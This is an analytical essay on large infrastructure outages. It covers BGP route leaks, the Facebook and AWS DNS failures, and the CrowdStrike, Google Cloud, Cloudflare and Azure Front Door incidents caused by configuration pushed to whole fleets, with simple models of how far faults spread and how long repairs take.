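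The titles give a service and a place but no cause. Between them, Gunawi and colleagues, Cetin, Donnellan and colleagues, and the blog Surfing Complexity describe the causes of eight of the events. The classification below is based on what went wrong first, and treats operators' commands and configuration changes as part of the control plane.

| Event | What went wrong first | Class |
|---|---|---|
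| April 2011, US East | Operators carried out a traffic shift incorrectly | Control plane |
| August 2011, Europe | The power supplier's transformer failed | Power |
| June 2012, US East | A lightning storm hit the power supply | Power |
| October 2012, US East | A program that monitored storage servers leaked memory | Unclear |
| September 2015, US East | Healthy database servers took themselves out of service | Control plane |
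| February 2017, US East | An engineer intervened to debug a billing system | Control plane |
| November 2020, US East | Added servers pushed a whole fleet past a limit on threads | Unclear |
| October 2025, US East | The system managing DNS records published wrong ones | Control plane |

(AWS dates the European event to 2014, but Gunawi and colleagues cite the summary as a 2011 document.)

Four of the eight outages began in the control plane and two with the power supply. The classification of the other two depends on how the planes are defined. Under Google's definitions, the November 2020 outage of Kinesis, AWS's data-streaming service, could be a data-plane failure because the servers hit an operating-system limit, or a management-plane failure because adding capacity was a planned operation. The other outage involved a monitoring program, which neither serves users nor directs the storage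 servers. Between four and six of the eight outages therefore count as control-plane failures. The European power failure also involved a coordination problem, because a controller failed to synchronise the backup generators.

Eight events are too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. People write about the outages they find interesting, so a small mistake that causes a widespread outage is more likely to be included than a failed electrical transformer.

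### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up* (2026), a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

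By the rule of what failed first, most of these outages cannot yet be classified:

- **Microsoft 365:** A failover spread the fault, and an overload followed. Coordination was therefore part of the spreading mechanism, which does not settle what failed first.
- **FAA:** A "network fault" could be a cut cable, a broken router or a bad configuration, so the plane is not established. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA needed to supervise its contractors more strictly, as Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) reports. This suggests that contractors' work contributed, without showing which part failed.
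- **NSA:** The director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. That makes a change the trigger, but the part that broke is not established.
- **JPMorgan Chase and Apple:** Not established.

At most two of the five have a known link to coordination or change, so it would be a mistake to count all five as control-plane failures just because networks and updates were involved.

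Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, asks whether an attack, faster software changes or a long-neglected problem was behind the cluster. It may also have been partly chance. Uptime recorded 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, or about two every six days. If outages arrive independently at that rate, the probability of eight or more in a given six-day period is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.0011,$$

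or about 1 in 900. A year has about 61 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them contains eight outages is about 1 in 15, and it is higher if the six days can start on any date. Reporters also look harder for further outages once a few have made the news, and their threshold may be lower than Uptime's, which leaves out the smallest incidents. A common cause such as hurried patching is still possible, but it would have to show up in the individual post-mortems, because the number of outages alone is weak evidence for it.

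## Routing and naming errors that cut off healthy machines

Incident counts suggest how often large outages begin in coordination software, while companies' post-mortems describe how a coordination fault can cut off working machines. In one common pattern, the servers run normally, but the published routing or naming information needed to reach them is wrong or missing. This has happened among thousands of independent networks with no central controller, and also inside companies that automate almost everything.

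### How a route leaks

When two networks connect to each other, usually either one is a customer that pays the other, its provider, to carry traffic to and from the rest of the internet, or the two are peers that exchange traffic for free. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* explains that a network should therefore pass a route from a provider or a peer only to its own customers. It can announce a customer's route to everyone, because the customer pays for the traffic.

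An announcement that breaks this rule is a route leak. Suppose a company buys internet access from two providers and, because of a configuration mistake, takes the routes to the whole internet that it receives from one and announces them to the other. The second provider now has an apparent path to much of the internet through the company's office. Operators usually set their routers to prefer paths through customers, so the provider may start sending large amounts of traffic through a connection far too small for it. Sriram (2016) notes in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* that a leak can also expose traffic to eavesdropping, and that most leaks come from accidental misconfiguration.

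BGP itself does not enforce the rule. Each operator writes filters for its own routers, and a router without filters accepts whatever its neighbour announces, compares it with the other paths it has, and announces the path it selects to others. A bad route can also displace a good one by being more specific. The number after the slash in an address block is how many leading bits its addresses share, so 104.20.0.0/20 covers $2^{32-20} = 4{,}096$ addresses, and 104.20.0.0/21 covers the first 2,048 of them. A router with routes for both blocks sends traffic for those 2,048 addresses along the /21 route, even if that path is much longer.

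### The June 2019 leak through Verizon

DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, used a "BGP optimizer" made by Noction. According to Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, the optimizer split address blocks into smaller ones so that DQE could steer traffic more finely inside its own network. For example, it split Cloudflare's 104.20.0.0/20 into two /21 blocks.

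On 24 June 2019 DQE announced these artificial routes to a customer, Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny also bought access from Verizon and passed the routes on to it. Verizon accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet. Networks around the world then sent traffic for Cloudflare, Amazon and the hosting company Linode through Verizon, Allegheny and DQE, whose links could not carry it. At the worst point Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic.

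Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the leak from public archives of routing data. The leak lasted from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC and included at least 101 routes for Cloudflare's addresses. In a quick count, another engineer found about 2,400 affected networks. Telecom Italia was among those that lost traffic despite its direct connection to Cloudflare, presumably because the false /21 routes took priority over the genuine /20 routes on that connection.

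The trigger was DQE's announcement of the routes to Allegheny, though Cloudflare's accounts don't explain why the routes escaped that morning. The damage then spread through routers that were following the protocol correctly. The defect was a lack of filtering in several places. DQE could have tagged the routes with a standard marker that tells neighbours not to export them. Verizon could have capped the number of routes it would accept from a small customer, or filtered them against a public registry, where DQE's entry listed the networks its customers were supposed to announce and did not include Cloudflare. Any one of these measures would probably have stopped the leak or kept it small.

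DQE withdrew the routes and ended the leak after a Cloudflare engineer reached it by phone. More than eight hours later, Verizon had not replied to Cloudflare.

IPv6, the newer address format, was unaffected because Allegheny did not use it. Many phones try both formats and use whichever connects first, so some users may have stayed online without noticing. Levy first took the rising IPv6 share of Cloudflare's traffic to Verizon as evidence of this, but then pointed out that the share would have risen anyway because IPv4 traffic fell.

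### The January 2026 leak from Miami

Cloudflare itself caused a route leak on 22 January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, explain that the company wanted one router in Miami to stop announcing the IPv6 addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. The router's export policy accepted a route if it was on a list of Bogotá addresses and was of the type "internal". Cloudflare's automation deleted the list, so the policy then accepted any route of the type "internal".

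Deleting the condition made the router's filter wider, because "internal" matched every route that Cloudflare's own routers passed to each other, including routes that had originally come from peers. At 20:25 UTC the router began announcing all of these IPv6 routes to its neighbours in Miami. Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers, received routes to Meta's addresses and passed them on.

The extra traffic congested Cloudflare's link between Miami and Atlanta. The router's firewall accepted only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers, so it discarded the rest, up to about 12 gigabits per second. Engineers began investigating at 20:40, and an operator reversed the change by hand ten minutes later.

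A routine clean-up triggered this incident because an automation tool could leave a policy with a condition that was far too broad. Cloudflare had suffered a very similar outage in 2020. The change reached only one router, the smallest possible rollout by number of machines, but it still affected other companies' traffic because neighbouring networks accepted the routes and spread them. Cloudflare's remedy is to patch the tool, block exports of any route that came from a peer or provider, and test new policies for empty or faulty conditions.

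### What the checks catch

The main defence against bad announcements is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of an address block publishes a signed record that names the networks allowed to announce it and the most specific block they may announce. Routers that perform origin validation reject announcements that contradict the record. Origin validation would catch a mistake like Pakistan Telecom's in 2008, when the company tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing part of YouTube's address space. The announcement spread, and YouTube's traffic worldwide went to Pakistan for about two hours (IPinfo, *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes*, 2026).

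RPKI would also have caught the 2019 leak, because Cloudflare's records allowed nothing more specific than a /20. AT&T was already rejecting invalid routes and was unaffected, which Levy calls a clear win for RPKI. But AT&T also used a filter that rejects a route from one of the internet's largest carriers if another of them appears further along the path. NTT and Telia used the same filter and were also unaffected, so AT&T's case does not show the effect of RPKI alone.

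The success would also have been partly luck. The leaked routes still correctly listed Cloudflare as their origin. Only their size was wrong, because the optimizer had split them. If DQE had leaked the original /20 routes, they would have passed validation.

Origin validation now works well against the errors it covers. IPinfo found that 70.3% of routed address blocks had a valid record in September 2026, up from 54.0% a year earlier. A typical valid route was visible from 596 of the routers that feed public archives, a typical route with no record from 595, and a typical invalid route from two. Part of this gap may come from local mistakes that would not have spread far anyway, but the gap is too large for them to explain most of it.

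But the January 2026 leak would have passed an origin check, because the error was in the middle of the paths, which still ended at Meta, the rightful holder of the addresses. The carriers' filter did not help either. Levy lists Telia among the networks the filter protected in 2019, but in 2026 the same network, now called Arelion, passed on some of the leaked routes. The filter looks for large carriers, and the path behind Lumen contained only Cloudflare and Meta, which are not among them.

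In *ASPA*, Zhang and Herdes describe Autonomous System Provider Authorization, one of the newer checks on a route's path, in which each network publishes a signed list of its providers. A normal path climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. A router can compare each step with the lists and reject a path that descends and then climbs again.

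Lumen received Meta's routes from its customer Cloudflare, so every step in the path should have gone from customer to provider. If Meta had published a list of its providers that did not include Cloudflare, and Lumen had been checking such lists, the step from Meta to Cloudflare would have made the path invalid. If Meta had published no list, the result would have been "Unknown". Routers do not reject unknown paths, because doing so would make most of the internet unreachable.

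In *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, Zhang (2026) counted lists from 4,136 networks on 16 November 2026, about 5% of the networks in the routing table. That percentage understates the protection, because a few large carriers appear in most paths. Cogent, for example, has published a record stating that it has no providers. That record alone would now let Verizon reject any copy of the 2019 leak that ran from Cogent to DQE, since DQE appears in that path as Cogent's provider. But in Levy's data, 20 of the 22 distinct path endings ran through the carrier now called Lumen, which has published no record. Those copies would still be "Unknown" unless DQE had published a list.

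The verification procedure is also still a draft. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* forecast the specifications for late 2026 at best. Even with full adoption, a provider could invent a link between itself and another network and announce the false path to its customers, because the lists contain only providers and can't show whether two networks are peers. Once routers start rejecting invalid paths, a network that leaves a provider off its list could also lose legitimate traffic.

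Another defence marks the route itself. Each operator configures its router with each neighbour's role, and the routers mark routes from providers and peers as "Only to Customer". A router with this feature will not export marked routes to a peer or provider, whatever its export policy. This feature would probably have stopped the Miami leak at its source. Cloudflare has begun to deploy it, but over three months in 2026 it saw only 67 of its thousands of neighbours setting the mark.

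Cloudflare also found that two of the largest carriers, GTT and Arelion, were removing the mark from routes that passed through them. They did this because malformed attributes (extra data attached to a route) had once made routers drop their connections and caused outages far from the source. But this precaution weakened the defence against a different routing failure. Arelion stopped after Cloudflare got in touch, but GTT was still removing the mark in August.

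BGP has no controller that can fail, so each leak began with a mistake at the edge and spread because other networks accepted the announcements. Agents that coordinate through a shared store have the same weakness, because a wrong entry by one agent can mislead all the others.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

The earlier account of Facebook's outage began with the withdrawal of the routes to its name servers. The company's own report, Facebook (2021), starts a step earlier, with the backbone, the private network that connects Facebook's data centres to each other and to smaller facilities near users. When someone opens the app, a nearby facility sends the request over the backbone to a data centre, which does most of the processing.

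During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity, but it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through. Facebook has never disclosed details of the command, the tool or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its blog post.

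The smaller facilities also answer DNS queries. Each one withdrew its route announcements if it could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. This rule makes sense when one facility loses its connection, because users then go to another that works. But when the backbone went down, all the facilities lost contact with the data centres and withdrew their routes at once, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

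The withdrawal was the most visible symptom of the outage, but it probably did not cause the outage for users. With the backbone down, the app could not have loaded even if its address had been easy to find. ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis*, based on outside measurements, found errors worldwide before DNS went down and for some time after it came back. So the website would not necessarily have worked, even though its address stayed reachable for much of the outage.

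The loss of DNS mattered more for the repair because it broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. They could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. An employee told NBC News, as quoted in The ISP Column (2021), that staff had no internal tools and could not get into outside ones either. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where its report says physical security slowed their entry. Once inside, they faced routers designed to be hard to modify. The outage lasted more than seven hours.

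The trigger was the maintenance command. The two latent defects were the bug in the audit tool and a withdrawal rule that did not account for all facilities failing at once. The damage spread over the backbone and then through DNS, and some of it went beyond Facebook. Devices kept looking up the missing addresses, and the head of the Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs on Security (2021) that stray DNS traffic rose 40% worldwide.

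When Facebook reconnected its backbone, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all users could have caused new crashes. Facebook restored services gradually, drawing on drills in which it deliberately shuts down a service or a whole region. It had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, and it said it would look for ways to do so and strengthen its testing generally.

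### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a DNS record that contained no addresses. The record was for the Northern Virginia region of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region that direct traffic to a large fleet of load balancers, and software must update the records as the fleet changes.

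AWS split this software into two parts. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address that customers use (an endpoint) and how much traffic each should get. The DNS Enactors apply the plans. There are three of them, in different availability zones, and each works independently so that updates continue if another one fails. The sequence of events just before 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October was:

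1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and started work. It then fell far behind, because it had to retry its updates for several endpoints.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. Another Enactor picked up a much newer one and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
3. The fast Enactor started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
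4. Meanwhile the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, and it did not check again.
5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every address disappeared from the endpoint's record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a later plan and engineers had to fix it by hand. Each update to the DNS service was a transaction, which prevented two Enactors from mixing their changes to one endpoint but not from writing them in the wrong order. Checking the plan's age as part of each write would have prevented out-of-order writes.

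The fault required at least two Enactors, so it could not have happened without redundancy, which fits Hochstein's conjecture. AWS does not say how many outages the extra Enactors have prevented.

The DNS fault lasted less than three hours. Engineers traced it by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25, and customers could connect again by 2:40 as cached DNS answers expired. But the whole outage lasted 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., so DynamoDB's own failure took up only about a fifth of it. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

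Most of the remaining time came from EC2, the virtual-machine service. A control-plane component called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical server, a time-limited claim it must renew every few minutes. Renewal required DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage, and EC2 could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Virtual machines already running were not affected, an example of static stability.

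When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases on a huge number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and joined the queue again, so the overload continued after its cause was gone. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers started limiting incoming work and restarting the manager's hosts, and by 5:28 all the servers had leases again.

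The next problem was a backlog in the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Some machines started without working connections, and the health checks for AWS's network load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, tested them too early. The checks alternated between failing and passing, even when the machines behind them were healthy. Each failure removed addresses from DNS, so hours after engineers had repaired DynamoDB's record, DNS was again leaving out working machines. The extra load slowed the health checks further, which set off automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. Connection errors fell only when engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m.

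The unusual delay in one Enactor, which AWS does not explain, triggered the outage by exposing an unnoticed race between the Enactors. The damage spread first to systems that depended on DynamoDB and then to those that needed to start virtual machines. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

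That cap on removals would address the weakness in Facebook's DNS facilities. In both systems, removing a unit that fails its check is safe only if most of the others are fine, because a shared fault that makes every check fail would remove every unit. The cap keeps some faulty units in service, but it also keeps healthy ones that the check has misjudged.

### Repair tools that need the broken system

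Engineers at both companies found the repair harder because their tools depended on the systems they were repairing. At AWS, temporary fixes restored "key internal tooling" only at 1:15 a.m., 37 minutes after engineers found the source of the fault. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25, so they could not easily carry out their own recovery plans.

Customers could not open support cases either. The AWS Support Center failed over to another region as designed, but a system that supplies account information began returning invalid responses that blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass that system if its responses were unsuccessful, but had not planned for responses that looked successful and were wrong.

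Automatic repairs can also depend on the broken system, as Azure's rollback system did in July 2026. Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire without renewal. When credentials expired during the outage, Redshift started replacing machines, but EC2 could not supply the replacements, and the affected clusters stayed unavailable while they waited. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main event ended.

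The effect on the length of an outage is easy to underestimate. Suppose a remote repair takes $r$ minutes, a repair on site takes $R$, and the remote tools are unavailable in a fraction $q$ of outages. The average repair then takes

$$(1 - q)\,r + q\,R.$$

With $r = 30$ and $R = 360$, the average is 33 minutes if $q$ is 1% and 195 minutes if $q$ is 50%. The relevant $q$ is the probability that the tools fail when there is an outage to repair. Tools that work 99.9% of the time may still be down in half of the outages that need them, if those outages are mostly failures of the network or DNS that the tools use.

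This gives some support to the claim that coordination failures are larger. Engineers can quickly reverse a bad configuration only while they can reach the machines, as the operator in Miami could. A fault that affects everyone is more likely to affect the repair tools as well, so the widest outages also tend to last longer. In the formula $f \cdot d \cdot b$, $d$ therefore rises with $b$ for some coordination faults.

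The obvious remedy is a separate way in that shares nothing with the main system. Facebook had an emergency network, but it also went down, for reasons the company has not explained. A separate way in also gives attackers another target. Facebook wrote that its security measures slowed the recovery but were worth it, because attacks are an everyday threat and an outage like this one should be rare. That is plausible, but an operator could keep strict controls and still test in a drill whether its staff can log in and reach a router while the company's DNS and main network are switched off.

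## Updates sent to every machine at once

In the Facebook and AWS outages, users lost contact with servers that were still running. A control plane can also break the servers themselves by sending all of them a file that crashes the software reading it. Large operators can send detection rules, usage limits and settings to a whole fleet within seconds or minutes.

Redundancy does not protect against a bad file sent to every machine, because the backup machines receive it too. This is called a common-cause failure. ThousandEyes gives the example of servers at sites in ten countries. Each site has its own power and network, but they all take their instructions from one source, so if those instructions are corrupt, all ten sites can fail.

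How far the damage goes depends on whether anyone can stop the delivery in time. Suppose a file spreads evenly through a fleet over $S$ minutes, and operators stop it $D$ minutes after the first machine fails. It then reaches a fraction

$$b = \min\left(1, \frac{D}{S}\right)$$

of the machines. If operators need ten minutes, a file that spreads over a day reaches 0.7% of the fleet, and a file that spreads in seconds reaches all of it.

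### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can detect when programs start and files change, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor by releasing new versions of its code and, between releases, by sending out "channel files" of detection rules, which a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to Channel File 291, which held rules for spotting attacks that abuse the mechanisms Windows programs use to communicate with each other.

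Sensor version 7.11 added support for these rules in February 2024. The definition of the new rule type listed 21 fields that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code passed only 20 values to the interpreter. Several checks failed to catch the mismatch, mostly because the test rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value.

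1. When CrowdStrike compiled the sensor, nothing compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code.
2. The automated tests used 12 fixed test cases, all with a wildcard in field 21.
3. A stress test on 5 March used a rule designed to match any value.
4. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April, and they worked, again because of wildcards.
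5. On 19 July a program called the Content Validator checked two more rules against the definition, which said 21 fields, and passed them.

One of the two July rules had a real pattern in field 21. CrowdStrike released them at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified the sensor of communication between programs, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

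Restarting usually did not help. The file was already on the disk, and the driver loads early in startup to catch attacks that begin before other programs run, so the computer crashed again. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, and computers that connected later were safe. But CrowdStrike acknowledged in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that some crashing computers could not stay online long enough to receive the correction.

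In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the broad economic and social effects to the kind of enterprises that use CrowdStrike.

People had to repair many of these machines by hand. Microsoft's *KB5042421* describes holding down the power button and going through several menus to restart Windows in safe mode, where the user might also need a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Microsoft later released a USB tool to automate the process. Some servers recovered after repeated restarts, according to Microsoft's *KB5042426*, presumably because they downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. Repairing a million machines by hand at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. By 29 July,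 ten days after the crash, about 99% of Windows sensors were online again.

### The delivery channel and the sensor

Whether this was a coordination failure is debatable. CrowdStrike's cloud service acts as a control plane, since it decides what millions of sensors should look for and publishes those decisions. The failure on 19 July also began there, when the validator passed a bad rule. The bug in the sensor had been on customers' machines for up to 142 days without doing any harm. The channel then delivered a file that triggered it on millions of machines in a little over an hour.

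On the other hand, the delivery system quickly sent out the file exactly as CrowdStrike's engineers had written it, and the crash happened in software on each machine. By the reasoning that Govindan and colleagues applied to control software that mishandled a broken link, the fault was in the data plane, because the sensor should have handled a bad file.

The channel accounts for the large $b$ in the product $f \cdot d \cdot b$, because a bug triggered by unusual local activity would have crashed only a few machines at a time. The sensor's position in the kernel accounts for much of $d$. If the sensor had been an ordinary program, the file would probably have stopped only the sensor, and CrowdStrike could have sent a replacement over the network. Either a perfect channel or a perfect sensor would have prevented the outage, so each accounts for all of the downtime if we measure a component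 by how much downtime perfecting it would remove. The outage is good evidence that a shared channel makes failures larger, but weak evidence on whether control planes fail more often.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

When a customer's program sends a request to a Google Cloud service, Service Control checks whether the customer is allowed to make it and is within its usage quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies rule changes to every region almost instantly. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces the full text of Google's incident report.

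On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release caused no failures because no existing policy used the new code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields, which Google (2025) called an invalid automated quota update, entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so in every region Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

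Dozens of Google Cloud products returned errors, as did Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet. Virtual machines and data streams that were already running kept working, another example of static stability.

Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had an off switch for the new code ready to send out after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out after 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. The large region in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read. Customers saw no public notice for about an hour because the status service was also down.

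Google wrote that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have caught the fault in staging, but that depends on when the bad policy arrived. If it had arrived while the flag was on for only a few projects, only those would have been affected. The same policy would have crashed the code in every region if the flag had already been on everywhere by 12 June. Google also promised to spread global data in increments, with time to detect problems, which would have helped in either case.

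Google also plans to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks malfunctions. BTW Media points out that this may be sensible for a low-risk quota check, but for an authorisation check it could cause a security incident worse than the downtime.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's proxy software handles traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to be automated. Cloudflare lists the traits the model examines, called features, in a file that it regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

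At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces this file. Database users could now see a second set of tables with the same columns, and the query that built the file did not specify which set to use, so it added duplicate entries to the file. The proxy had memory reserved for 200 features, and about 60 were in use, but the new file exceeded the limit and the newer version of the proxy crashed. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled in size, which does not quite fit, because doubling 60 features gives only 120, still below the limit of 200.

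The older version of the proxy did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Customers with rules against bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. This failure was silent and, in this case, milder than a crash. Engineers later moved two internal services back to the older proxy to reduce the damage.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause. Cloudflare was changing the database permissions one part of the cluster at a time, so each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on where the query ran. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which they mistook for an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at about the same time by coincidence, making an attack seem more likely. Engineers first concentrated on Workers KV, a storage service that was returning errors because it relied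 on the proxy.

By 13:37, Cloudflare's engineers were confident that the file was to blame. They stopped new files from going out at 14:24, sent a good one to the whole network by 14:30, and had every service back by 17:06. Rolling out the permissions change in stages did not limit the outage, because even one updated part of the cluster could produce a bad file that went to every machine.

### How fast each fault spread and how long it lasted

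| | CrowdStrike | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spread | Under 78 minutes | Seconds | Seconds for each file |
| First sign to investigation | Not published | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| First sign to cause | Not published | 10 minutes | About 2 hours |
| First sign to stopping the fault | 78 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| Full recovery | More than a week | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products | 5 hours 38 minutes |

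(The times for Cloudflare start at 11:28, when its timeline records the first errors for customers, and those for CrowdStrike and Google start when the bad data went out.)

Google and Cloudflare both noticed their outages within minutes, but Cloudflare's was harder to diagnose. Google's software crashed while reading a record that had just changed. Cloudflare had changed database permissions, which affected a query, then a file, then the proxy, and finally the storage service, where engineers looked first.

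CrowdStrike withdrew its file in less than half the time Cloudflare needed, but its recovery took by far the longest. Google's and Cloudflare's machines could still receive a fix over the network, whereas the CrowdStrike fault had disabled that channel on the computers stuck in a restart loop. For those computers, the fraction $q$ of cases in which remote tools are unavailable, used in the formula for average repair time, was close to 1.

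Spreading each file evenly over 24 hours would have limited the fault to about 3% of Google's fleet, 5% of CrowdStrike's and 12% of Cloudflare's, if each company had still taken as long to stop it. These figures are rough, because a fault on a few machines produces fewer errors and may take longer to notice, though it also leaves healthy machines to compare with the broken ones.

### Why code went out in stages and data did not

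All three companies already used staged rollouts for code. CrowdStrike tried new sensor versions on its own staff and then on early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Cloudflare released software first to its employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans, and could reverse a bad release automatically. Neither company did this for data updates. CrowdStrike customers who chose an older sensor still received Channel File 291 along with everyone else, and their machines crashed if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

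One reason was speed. CrowdStrike designed its channel files to respond to new threats "at operational speed", and Cloudflare wanted its bot detection to keep up with attackers who change tactics quickly. Google's reason was consistency, since a global quota is hard to enforce if regions have different values for it.

Speed is a weaker reason to update every machine at once than it seems. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a change can reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds, but near-instant delivery "is rarely necessary". Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which carries web traffic to customers' applications, updates its attack signatures every day through several stages that take more than 12 hours. Speed matters more in emergencies, such as on 5 December 2025, when Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular web framework, and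 broke 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Even then, a delay of a few minutes might have limited the damage without giving attackers much more time.

Another reason may be that engineers think of data as harmless. CrowdStrike stressed that its channel files are "configuration data", not code or a kernel driver. That is true in a narrow sense, but a detection rule determines which values the interpreter reads, and so what the driver does. Microsoft certifies each new sensor release, and CrowdStrike tests it with the channel files that exist at the time. A later file changes the behaviour of a driver that has already been certified and tested.

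A program's behavior depends on both its code and its data, so a staged code release tests only the parts of the new code that current data uses. At all three companies, the faulty code was in place before the data that triggered the failure. The gap was months at CrowdStrike and two weeks at Google, while Cloudflare does not give the age of its 200-feature limit. A staged rollout of the code could have found these faults only if the bad data had arrived during it. Staging the data as well would have tested the combination on a few machines first.

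Gradual rollouts are awkward for data that changes often. Cloudflare replaces its feature file every five minutes, so a rollout lasting a day would have up to 288 versions in progress at once. A machine can instead check each file before using it and keep the previous one if the check fails. Static stability alone does not protect against a bad file, because once a machine accepts the file, it becomes the machine's last known state. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that its proxy would now reject a feature file it could not read and keep using the old one, and that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually.

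### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Azure Front Door released its customers' settings in stages but still had two outages in one month. A protection system called ConfigShield sent each batch of settings to a few test sites first and widened the release only if errors and delays stayed low. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain what went wrong.

On 7 October a defect in the control plane produced settings that the servers could not process, and ConfigShield blocked those settings. Two days later, during ordinary maintenance, engineers tried to clean up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed ConfigShield. The data reached the next stage and crashed some servers, mostly in Europe and Africa. The accident fits Hochstein's conjecture about manual interventions.

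On 29 October, another set of bad settings passed every health check without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The checks missed the problem because the crash happened after the servers had loaded the settings, in a background process that frees memory after an update. The rollout took five to ten minutes, so the settings reached every server before the first failure. They had also overwritten the "last known good" copy that the system kept for automatic rollback. The crash brought down the process that managed each server, and restarting it meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

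A delayed crash increases $D$ in the formula $b = \min(1, D/S)$. If a fault takes 20 minutes to appear, a ten-minute rollout gives no protection, however many stages it has. Microsoft's changes address both $D$ and $S$. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, so a bad batch should show up within 10 seconds, and Microsoft lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes. The company wants to shorten the rollout again once each server has a separate process, called the Food Taster, that loads new settings before the processes serving customers do.

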